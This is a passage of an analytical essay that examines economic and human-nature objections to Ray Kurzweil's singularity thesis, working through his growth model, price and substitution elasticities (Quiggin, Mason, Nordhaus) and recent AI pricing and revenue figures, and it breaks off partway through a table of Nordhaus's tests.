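# Objections to Kurzweil's singularity thesis from economics and theories of human nature

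## What Kurzweil claims and which premises the objections attack

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that around 2045 people will merge with machine intelligence far more powerful than their own. He calls this merger, and the rapid change around it, the Singularity. Kurzweil led the development of the first optical character recognition software that could read any ordinary typeface, and is now a principal researcher at Google. He set out the prediction at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated it in a 2024 sequel.

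Critics have disputed almost every part of Kurzweil's thesis. Two groups of objections bear on whether the Singularity will arrive at all. The economic objections concern what cheap computing can do for an economy in which most goods and tasks are not computing. The objections from theories of human nature concern whether intelligence needs a living body, whether a person could survive a merger with a machine, and whether people would want one.

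### What the word means

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition could fit many upheavals. The sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), defines it more narrowly as the event in which people extend their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud", meaning simulated neurons running on remote computers, and so gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The narrower definition is more useful to test because it describes an event that either happens or does not.

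Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, before either book was published, as the year by which a machine would pass the Turing test. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He has a bet about the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traces the idea of a singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge in the 1980s and 1990s. Good's version is the easiest to confuse with Kurzweil's. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design their successors without human help. Kurzweil expects something similar, and imagines scientists a thousand times more intelligent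 than today's, whose first achievement is to make themselves more intelligent still. But in his account people take part in the process by merging with machines. If an intelligence explosion took place in a data centre and left human beings as they are, it would not be Kurzweil's Singularity. An argument that people cannot merge with machines may therefore defeat Kurzweil's thesis without affecting Good's.

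In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, such as t = T for the function 1/(T − t). An exponential curve has no such point because it is finite at every date, however steep it becomes. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection in the essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", and Kurzweil (2006) conceded the mathematics in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He explained that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. Densities at the horizon are not infinite, and he did not expect infinite growth either.

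In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that the curve looks the same everywhere and gave an example based on its effects instead. When the early Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared; when the internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the consequences were enormous. That seems right, but it makes the knee a claim about effects on society, which a chart of computing power cannot establish.

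### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, evolutionary processes, among which he includes technology, use the methods produced at one stage to create the next. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives computer design as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers worked at computers, which filled in many details of the next generation's design. Better tools shorten the time it takes to make still better tools, so the rate of progress rises.

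Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology eventually reaches its limits. Each approach to a problem, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then rapid, then levels off as the approach matures. As growth levels off, pressure builds for a replacement and research money moves towards it. Transistors, for example, already had a niche in portable radios by the time engineers in the 1950s could shrink vacuum tubes no further. The new paradigm starts its own S-curve near the top of the last one, and a long series of these curves approximates a continuing exponential.

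Kurzweil measures progress in computing by price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. In the 2001 essay he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, covering five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth paradigm.

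This is real evidence about computing, but the law as Kurzweil states it also covers all of technology and biological evolution, where the support is thinner. He claims, for instance, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Unlike computations per dollar, years of progress can't be counted, and the figure depends heavily on which inventions go on the list. A review on the forum LessWrong, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, argues that he picked technologies that fit the law and passed over plenty that violate it.

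In the exchange with Kelly, Kurzweil rejected an attempt to extend one of his own charts into the future. He said that a straight line on a logarithmic scale may be extended only if new paradigms are available to continue the growth and will not saturate. The law therefore does not guarantee a successor technology, because people have to find each one and fund the search.

### The growth model in the 2001 essay

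The essay contains a small model of the feedback. V is the power of computing per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The C's are constants. There are two assumptions:

V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × ∫₀ᵗ V dt

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes each new increment of knowledge proportional to the computing power available at that moment. Put together, they make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to itself (dW/dt = C₁C₂W), and anything that does so grows exponentially from whatever stock it starts with. Kurzweil writes the result as

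V = Cₐ × C_b^(C_c × t)

His data showed growth speeding up, though, so he adds spending. Let N be expenditure on computation, and let it grow exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates with the total amount of computing rather than with the power of a single machine:

W = C₂ × ∫₀ᵗ (N × V) dt

Kurzweil gives the solution as V = Cₐ × (C_b^(C_c × t))^(C_d × t) and calls it a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. There is a slip here. The printed formula simplifies to Cₐ × C_b^(C_c × C_d × t²), in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. His assumptions do lead to a true double exponential if one solves them correctly, and the curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is one as well:

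calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

So the error does no harm to the argument, but the assumptions matter more. Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to Wᵃ instead of W. If a is even slightly below 1, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, growth in the simple model slows from exponential to a power of time. If a is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the mathematical singularity that Kurzweil says he does not mean. Growth is exponential only if a is exactly 1. Kurzweil defends the linear link between knowledge and computing power as conservative, on the ground that innovations multiply each other's effects, but he does not derive it. He also assumes the growth of N rather than deriving it. The model includes no processes that run at a fixed speed, such as building factories or running clinical trials,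 and no limit on customers' demand for computing.

### Five premises

Kurzweil does not set out his case as a numbered argument. Reconstructed as one, it needs at least these premises:

1. The price-performance of computing keeps growing exponentially.
2. This growth yields machine intelligence at the human level, and then above it.
3. The gains spread through the whole economy.
4. Human persons can extend themselves into machines.
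5. People will want to do this and will not stop it.

Kurzweil acknowledges that 2 does not follow automatically from 1, because the hardware is necessary but not sufficient. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second in each connection) and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. For the software he relied mostly on reverse-engineering the brain, and told Kelly in 2006 that researchers would work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years. The 2024 book gives much of the credit to artificial neural networks with many layers, which became practical once computing was cheap enough. His predicted date stayed at 2029 even though the main route to it changed. That could be luck, or it could support his view that cheap computing will make the software possible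 by one route or another.

Kurzweil also supports premise 2 by pointing to sceptics' failed predictions. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image. Google showed a system that did it the next month. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Kurzweil made the same kind of argument at a conference, listing things computers now did that critics had said they could not do. The list is good evidence against confident claims of impossibility but weaker evidence for a date, because it gives little indication of how hard the remaining tasks are.

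Premise 3 rests largely on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil forecast that devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. If they did, the prices of manufactured goods would follow the same trend as the price of computing. Premise 4 rests on links between the brain and the cloud, which Kurzweil expects in the 2030s, and on his view that a person is a pattern of information. Premise 5 rests on his own theory of human nature, in which he describes humanity as the species that inherently seeks to reach beyond its limits.

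The economic objections mainly attack premise 3. They also bear on premise 1, because the second version of the growth model needs spending to keep rising. The objections from theories of human nature attack premises 2, 4 and 5. An objection to one premise need not weaken the others, and the world would still be very strange if only the first two premises held.

### The criticisms Kurzweil answers

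Chapter 9 of the 2005 book, "Response to Critics", deals with fourteen criticisms. The table summarizes Kurzweil's own account of them, and its last column lists the premise each one mainly threatens. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints part of that account.

| Criticism | Kurzweil's reply | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Incredulity: such change is unbelievable | Single projects are unpredictable, but overall trends are smooth | All |
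| Malthus: exponential growth exhausts its resources | Limits exist, but they lie far beyond what the Singularity needs | 1 |
| Software: programs lag behind hardware | Software improves too, and brain research will supply methods | 2 |
| Analog processing: digital machines are too rigid | Digital machines can simulate analog processes to any accuracy | 2 |
| Complexity of neural processing | Realistic models of several dozen brain regions already exist | 2 |
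| Microtubules: the mind needs quantum computing | No evidence shows this, and machines could use quantum effects too | 2, 4 |
| Church-Turing thesis: machines cannot solve some problems | People cannot solve them in general either | 2 |
| Failure rates: complex systems break down | Critical systems rarely fail, and human intelligence is imperfect too | 2 |
| Lock-in: old infrastructure blocks new technology | Information technology shows no such effect | 3 |
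| Ontology: a computer follows rules and understands nothing | Understanding belongs to the whole system, as it does in a brain | 2, 4 |
| Rich-poor divide: only the rich will benefit | Prices soon fall to almost nothing | 3 |
| Government regulation will stop it | Regulation has had little measurable effect so far | 5 |
| Theism: matter cannot account for mind | Complex patterns of matter and energy are enough | 2, 4 |
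| Holism: organisms have properties that machines lack | Machines can use the same principles of design | 2 |

Many of the objections on the list attack premise 2, but few are economic. The lock-in objection comes closest. Kurzweil replies that it is "specifically information processes" that grow exponentially, and he leaves energy and transport to future nanotechnology. He therefore accepts the economist's starting point, that not everything grows exponentially. The objection about the rich-poor divide is about who gets the gains, on the assumption that they arrive. The list omits the objections that output may depend on tasks that do not speed up, that abundance may remove the reason to pay for further progress, and that demand may stop growing as prices fall.

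The list covers objections from human nature somewhat better. Its entries on holism and neural complexity both come close to the claim that intelligence needs a living body. The biologist Thomas Ray, whom Kurzweil quotes, points out that the blood supply keeps the brain alive and also carries hormones that take part in its processing. The entry on regulation covers one way people might stop the process, but the list has no entry for people who do not want to merge with machines, or for personal identity.

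A subject missing from chapter 9 may appear elsewhere in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which discusses economics and deflation in chapter 2, identity in chapter 7, and deliberately giving up technologies in chapter 8.

### Premises 1 and 2 in late 2026

On premise 1, Kurzweil's 2024 book estimates that the price-performance of computing doubles about every sixteen months, using data through 2023. That is fast exponential growth, but not the double exponential growth he described in 2001. He reported then that price-performance was doubling every year, and his fitted curve, extended to 2023, implies a doubling about every eleven months. The two series may count operations somewhat differently, but on his own figures the acceleration seems to have stopped. AI test scores cannot show whether it has, because a better score can come from a bigger budget as easily as from cheaper computing.

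Premise 2 has fared better. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length. It is less clear how well AI systems can do open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents worked on unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In July 2026, forecasts on the website Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, on either side of Kurzweil's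 date of 2029.

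## What happens to spending when computing keeps getting cheaper

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the law of accelerating returns is "fundamentally an economic theory", and the economist Arnold Kling quoted this at the start of his response, *Kurzweilomics* (2005). Kurzweil had argued in a 2001 essay that competition between firms drives technology forward, so somebody has to keep paying for each new generation of computers. His growth model assumes that spending on computation rises exponentially, but a falling price can make buyers spend either more or less.

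### Kurzweil's reply to the fear of deflation

In a talk two years after the book, Kurzweil (2007) said that the price-performance of electronics doubled every year, so a buyer could get the same capability a year later for half the money. He said economists worried that buyers would consume somewhat more each year but not twice as much, so spending on information technology would shrink in dollars. The whole economy would then shrink too once information technology made up most of it, which Kurzweil expected in the 2020s. He replied that buyers had more than doubled their consumption every year, and that information technology "of every kind" had grown by 18% a year in constant dollars for 45 years.

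*The Singularity Is Near* gives a slightly different figure, with semiconductor revenues growing by 17% a year over half a century while prices fell by 40 to 50% a year. That figure covers chips and the other covers all information technology, so both could be right, and the argument works equally well with either.

Kurzweil argues that cheaper computing opens up new uses. Nobody bought an iPod in the early 1990s, when he estimates it would have cost $10,000. He expected genome sequencing to find new uses too once its price fell to $1,000. In the book he also appeals to the "inherently insatiable" wants of consumers, which is a weaker argument. People with unlimited wants may still want only a limited amount of computing, and spend what they save on holidays or medical care. The economy would not shrink in that case, so the fear he attributes to economists is also mistaken, but computing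 would matter less and less to the economy.

### Price elasticity of demand

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. For large price changes it is simplest to assume that the elasticity, written ε, stays constant. If P is the price, Q the quantity and k a constant, then

Q = k × P^(−ε)

spending = P × Q = k × P^(1 − ε)

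When the price of computing halves, spending changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of one, people buy twice as much and spend the same amount. If the price halves every year, Kurzweil's 18% annual growth in spending requires 2^(ε − 1) = 1.18, or an elasticity of about 1.24. People then buy about 2.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. At an elasticity of 0.8, they buy 1.7 times as much, but their spending falls by about 13% a year. After ten years, the price is about a thousandth of its starting level in both cases, but spending is five times as high at an elasticity of 1.24 and a quarter as high at 0.8.

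The estimate of 1.24 holds only if the falling price caused all the growth, but incomes also rose over those 45 years. If spending would have grown by 3% a year at a constant price, the estimate falls to 1.20. Accounting for advertising, better networks and people learning to use computers would lower it further.

Elasticity also supplies what Kurzweil's growth model lacks, a reason for spending to grow. If spending depends only on price, it is proportional to V^(ε − 1), where V is again computing power per dollar, and the model reduces to

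dW/dt = C × W^ε

where W is knowledge of how to build computers and C is a constant. As before, growth is exponential only if the exponent is exactly one, and the exponent is now the elasticity of demand. At 1.24, every thousandfold gain in price-performance would make the growth rate about five times higher. Kurzweil's figures do show growth speeding up during the twentieth century, but they show no further acceleration between 2001 and 2023. So if falling prices went on bringing in more money after 2001, harder engineering problems probably absorbed it.

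### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin had little patience with most of Kurzweil's 2005 book, but he thought the argument from Moore's law deserved an answer. Writing as John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he pointed out that a doubling every two years makes computing a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, which could lead to either of two very different economies.

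In one of Quiggin's scenarios, computers keep doing mostly what they do now, only faster. Computing becomes effectively free, and its contribution to growth shrinks to zero. The rest of the economy carries on as before, which Quiggin took to mean almost no growth, because productivity growth outside computing had been slowing for decades.

In the other, digital technology takes over one activity after another, as it had already done with music and photography, and each then improves at the pace of computing. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where technical progress had run at 4 or 5% a year for decades before jumping to about 70% a year around 1990. As evidence, he cited the move from 2400-baud modems to megabit broadband in fifteen years. That is closer to 50% a year if the broadband carried one megabit per second, and 70% if it carried about seven. Either rate, sustained across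 much of the economy for a few years, would make ordinary economic forecasts useless.

Quiggin used elasticity of demand to tell the two apart. Above one, computing takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper. Below one, its share falls. Only at a value very close to one does the economy continue on its familiar path of about 3% growth a year. Economists call a result like this a knife-edge, because steady growth depends on a single value of one parameter. (How easily digital products replace other things is strictly a matter of the elasticity of substitution, a separate quantity.)

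The economy had grown steadily for decades, so it would be suspicious if steady growth required an elasticity of exactly one. Quiggin suggested why the elasticity might settle near that value. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement in the result takes a multiple of the computation that the last one took, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only linear progress. He admitted in 2005 that he still had to work this point through. When he republished the review as John Q (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, he added that early progress on such a problem may be fast, while the easy components last, before the exponential component dominates.

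Suppose a forecast improves by the same amount each time the computing behind it doubles, and a buyer values each of these improvements equally. The value of Q units of computing is then A × log Q, where A is a constant, and one more unit is worth A/Q. The buyer keeps buying until that equals the price, P, so P × Q = A. Spending therefore stays the same whatever happens to the price, and the price elasticity of demand is exactly one.

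The weather-forecasting argument justifies the knife-edge elasticity of one, but only for buyers who value each improvement as much as the last. A translation program that makes fewer mistakes every year may be of little use to a law firm until it is nearly perfect, and then be worth a great deal. The elasticity is above one when later improvements are worth more than earlier ones, and below one when they are worth less. We therefore can't use the argument to determine whether the elasticity for the whole economy will be above or below one.

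Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot", which is close to the 1.24 implied by Kurzweil's figures. He noted that information technology had taken a much larger share of investment, but that the part of the economy it mainly drove was still small. According to research summarized by the Cato Institute, a think tank, the industries producing information technology averaged only 2.5% of US output over the postwar period. Starting from that share, an industry whose sales grow by 18% a year would overtake the rest of the economy, growing at 3%, in about 27 years. Kurzweil's forecast that information technology would make up most of the economy in the 2020s is therefore a fairly straightforward extension of the trend, though a little early.

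The two men disagreed mainly about whether to extend it. Quiggin thought the whole process could slow down as increasingly demanding software used up each gain in hardware. He called the Singularity science fiction for the time being, but he would not rule out the high-growth case and thought even a small probability of it was worth planning for.

### Mason's objection to the measurements

The economist J. W. Mason replied in a comment on Quiggin's 2012 post that estimates of the elasticity were probably too high. Consumption of a new good starts from zero, so it is bound to grow quickly at first, whatever happens to the price. People also bought more computing for reasons besides its price.

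His third reason is that statisticians adjust price indexes for quality, so a computer twice as good counts as two. Mason imagined a country that buys a million computers at $1,000 each two years in a row. If statisticians judge the second year's machines to be 10% better, they record 10% more computing at a price about 10% lower, which makes the elasticity one. That figure comes entirely from the adjustment, because buyers' behaviour hasn't changed.

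It is hard to decide how much improvement in quality to count when measuring how fast computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil's 2001 essay lists speech recognition software that cost $5,000 in 1985, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and $50 in 2000, with a vocabulary of 100,000. The price fell by about 26% a year, and the price per word of vocabulary by about 46%. Neither figure includes the improvement in accuracy, which he rated as poor in 1985 and good in 2000. Estimates for hardware vary almost as widely. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* reports annual price declines of 15 to 30% in early studies of computers and 25 to 45% in recent ones. The economist DeLong gives 10 to 20% a year for information and communications equipment over nearly forty years.

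Mason's objection is correct as far as it goes, but it applies in both directions. With S for spending, and the subscripts marking the earlier and later year, the elasticity implied by any pair of years is

ε = 1 + log(S₂/S₁) / log(P₁/P₂)

The larger the measured fall in price, the closer this comes to one, from above as well as from below.

| Measured fall in price per year | Elasticity if spending grows 18% | Elasticity if spending is flat | Elasticity if spending falls 5% |
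|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.57 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 45% | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

If Kurzweil overstates the fall in prices, he understates the price elasticity of demand. What matters most for Quiggin's argument is whether that elasticity is above or below one, which depends only on whether spending rises or falls as prices fall. Spending can be measured in dollars without adjusting for quality, though other causes can also change it.

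Mason looked at dollar values, using official US figures, and found that the country's stock of computers rose by only 3% at current prices between 2001 and 2011, while the stock of business equipment and software as a whole rose by 39%. The quantity index for computers, which adjusts for quality, rose by 133% over the same period. Together, the two computer figures imply that the quality-adjusted price fell by 56% and that the elasticity was about 1.04.

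He concluded that spending on computers had steadily declined as a share of the total even though Moore's law had continued, and wrote, "Jury's in: no singularity for us." *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), offers a similar explanation in a footnote: each further tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to buyers than the last, so they will pay less for it.

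Mason's chosen decade began just after a boom in technology investment had collapsed, which makes the growth in computers look weaker. He also counted only computers. A household that kept its old desktop and bought a smartphone, or a firm that rented computing from a data centre abroad, may have spent more on computing without adding to the value of the US stock of computers. Even so, Kurzweil had claimed 18% annual growth for every kind of information technology, and the trend clearly did not hold for computers during those ten years.

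### Customers' spending on AI in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have since given buyers a new use for computing, and the price of using them has fallen faster than anything in Kurzweil's charts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the price per token (a unit of text a little shorter than a word) of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the scores Epoch examined, the annual factor ranged from 9 to 900. The steepest falls came in the latest year, and Epoch warned that they might not last.

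Prices per token can mislead, because a newer model may use many more tokens to answer the same question. The cost of solving a problem is closer to what a customer cares about. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23 a year on AIME 2024, both sets of mathematics problems. Even the slower decline is 69% a year, well beyond Kurzweil's 50%. But these are test problems with known answers. A company that gives an AI system a week of bookkeeping also pays for checking the work and for failed attempts, and benchmark prices leave those costs out.

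Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models. A given result gets cheaper very quickly, but the best available result can become more expensive, so customers who always move to the newest system may see their bills rise. This resembles Quiggin's worry about heavier software, except that here the extra computation does improve the answers, though perhaps as slowly as it has improved weather forecasts.

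AI companies' revenue has so far risen much too fast for an elasticity below one. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's annualized revenue as $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. (Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year.) *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) puts the figure above $40 billion. In September, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, though from unnamed sources. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026), which also relied on an unnamed source.

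OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of about 3.3 between 2024 and 2025. If prices fell by a factor of 3.23 a year, that growth implies a price elasticity of demand of about 2. If they fell by a factor of 900, it implies about 1.2. This range is too wide to be a very useful estimate, but all of it is above one, which means that spending rises as prices fall.

Mason's 2012 verdict therefore looks premature. He was right about computers in the decade he examined, but he should not have treated the matter as closed. The elasticity of demand for computing is evidently not constant. It can stay near one for ten years, while cheaper machines are put to the same uses, and then rise when the price falls far enough to make a new use possible. Kurzweil made this point about iPods and genomes, and it is the best evidence for his side. It does not let anyone forecast when the next such use will appear or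 how large it will be.

Mason's other two reasons for caution apply fully to AI. Paid AI services hardly existed before 2022, so their sales had to grow from almost nothing. By 2026 the systems could also do things that no customer could have bought at any price in 2023, and some of the new revenue comes from those abilities rather than from lower prices. Two companies' sales are also weak evidence of total spending on computing, because customers may have cut spending on other software to pay for AI.

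### Investors' spending

Much larger sums are going into data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The planned spending, which covers more than AI, is about seven times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic if OpenAI's is $40 billion, and more than five times if it is $70 billion. The comparison is rough, because a data centre earns money for years and the four companies also have AI customers of their own. But most of this money is a bet on what customers will pay later, so an elasticity calculated from it would measure investors' expectations.

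Semiconductor revenues, which Kurzweil took as proof that buyers want ever more computing, combine companies' investment with spending by the public. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, doubled its revenue to $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, as Fortune reported that August. By Kurzweil's method, this shows a huge rise in demand. But many of the buyers were companies building data centres, and if their customers fail to appear, chip revenue will fall even if what the public wants from computers stays the same.

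Investors' money can also distort the price customers pay. An AI company with generous backers can sell its service for less than it costs to provide. If the backers lose patience, the company has to raise its price, and when elasticity is high, customers then spend less in total. At an elasticity of 1.5, doubling the price cuts spending by about 29%.

The collapse of internet companies' shares after 2000 is a precedent. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that the boom and bust were confined to the stock market. Online sales to consumers rose smoothly throughout, from $1.8 billion in 1997 to $70 billion in 2002, and online sales between businesses rose from $56 billion in 1999 to $482 billion in 2002. Customers did keep buying online, as he says, but they bought largely ordinary goods and services, and over the next ten years the dollar value of the country's computers hardly changed,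 on Mason's figures. If investors in AI pull back, the same could happen, with people using AI for more of their work while paying very little for the computing behind it.

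## Goods and tasks that cheap computing does not replace

Even if customers spend more and more on computing, the rest of the economy will not necessarily grow faster. A restaurant can double its computing budget and still need the same cooks, kitchen and food. Kurzweil's third premise, that the gains spread through the whole economy, therefore depends on how far computing can replace other goods and tasks. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

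### Elasticity of substitution and Baumol's cost disease

The elasticity of substitution between two goods, or σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of the quantities bought changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, and people then buy 1.2% more computing per haircut, σ is 1.2. Two goods are elastic substitutes when σ is above one and inelastic substitutes when it is below one. When σ is zero, people use the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The same measure applies to inputs in production, such as machines and workers. For a good that makes up a small share of people's spending, σ is nearly equal to the price elasticity of demand that Quiggin used.

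The economist William Baumol, who studied the performing arts in the 1960s, described what can happen when σ is below one. A symphony takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did a century ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more. Orchestras still have to raise pay to keep players from leaving for better jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences go to nearly as many concerts as before, they spend a growing share of their income on them. Across a whole economy, this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, moves spending towards the industries whose productivity grows slowly, and overall growth slows towards their pace.

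Computing could then follow Kurzweil's curve for as long as he likes while becoming a smaller and smaller part of the economy.

### When consumers choose between computing and other goods

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, turned this idea into a test of the Singularity. He defines a Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. This is a reasonable test of Kurzweil's third premise, although people could reach that growth rate without merging with machines, as they do in Kurzweil's Singularity. Nordhaus's main result is that growth accelerates only if information and conventional goods are elastic substitutes, in consumption or in production. If they are inelastic in both, rapid progress in computing "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

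On the consumers' side, his model has two goods, information and handicrafts, both made from the same input. Let Q₁ and P₁ be the quantity and price of information, Q₂ and P₂ those of handicrafts, and k a constant. If σ stays the same at all prices,

Q₁/Q₂ = k × (P₁/P₂)^(−σ)

Multiplying both sides by P₁/P₂ gives the ratio of spending on the two goods:

S₁/S₂ = k × (P₁/P₂)^(1 − σ)

Competition makes each price fall, relative to wages, as fast as productivity rises. If productivity grows at rates h₁ and h₂, the price ratio therefore falls at the rate h₁ − h₂, and

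growth rate of S₁/S₂ = (σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

These rates are continuous, meaning they measure the change in the natural logarithm per year. With a productivity growth gap of 0.5 a year and no productivity growth in handicrafts, computing doubles its output per dollar every sixteen or seventeen months, close to the estimate in Kurzweil's 2024 book. If σ is 1.2, the spending ratio grows at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year. If the information sector starts with 5% of spending, the ratio starts at 5/95. It reaches one, meaning the sector makes up half the economy, after ln(95/5)/0.1, or about 29 years. If σ is 0.8, the ratio shrinks at the same rate, and after 29 years the information sector receives less than 0.3% of spending.

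A small difference in σ thus decides the outcome, which is hard to predict from the early years. In the growing case, information's share rises by less than half a percentage point in the first year but by about 2.5 points a year around the halfway mark. A forecaster who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would expect the sector to need about 90 years.

Nordhaus applied the rule to American spending on information processing equipment, which made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000 while its relative price fell by about 10% a year. A σ of 1.25 would raise the share to 2.6% after a decade, which he says is almost exactly what happened. But the sector is so small that, in his example, the shift raises consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points over the whole decade.

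If consumers eventually spend nearly all their money on information, overall growth rises only to the information sector's own rate. Nordhaus therefore says that substitution by consumers cannot produce a Singularity in the sense of unbounded growth. But it could push growth above his 20% threshold, because a sector that improves at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year grows by about 65% annually.

### When computing is an input to production

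Unbounded growth becomes possible when computers help to make more computers. In Nordhaus's model of production, the inputs are information capital, K, and labour, L, which stands for everything else. A is the productivity of information capital and grows at a constant rate h. Output is Y = F(A × K, L), where F is the production function. Savers turn a fraction s of output into new capital, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. Output then grows at

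α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one per cent. In a competitive economy, α is also capital's share of income.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one, capital's share of income (α) falls towards zero as capital becomes abundant. Output growth slows to the growth rate of the labour force, so output per person stops rising. If σ is exactly one, α stays constant and output per person grows at α × h/(1 − α), where h is the rate at which capital improves. If capital earns a third of income and improves at 10% a year, output per person grows at 5% a year.

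If σ is above one, α rises towards one and labour ceases to matter for output. Production approaches Y = c × A × K, with c a constant, so

growth of K = s × c × A − δ

Because A rises exponentially, the growth rate of capital eventually does too. Output follows a double exponential, the same kind of curve that Kurzweil fitted to computing in 2001. It soon becomes very large but is finite at every date. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, 10% annual improvement in capital and a σ of 1.25, and growth went off his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, but by year 80 their wages were growing by 200% a year. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, the rate of innovation never changes here, so the acceleration in growth comes entirely from investment and substitution.

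### Nordhaus's tests

An economy heading for this outcome should show signs of it, and Nordhaus looked for them in American data. For consumers, he compared changes in price and spending across 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which is Baumol's disease rather than its opposite. The effect slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1% a year. Six information industries, including telephones and internet services, did gain share as their prices fell, but their data showed no consistent pattern of elastic demand.

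The table gives the six tests of the production model, with results from the 2017 draft. (Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.)

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Non-farm business, 1948–2014: estimates range from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
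| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014: growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | All income except pay, 1948–2015: the share rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive, but about a century away, give or take 20 years |
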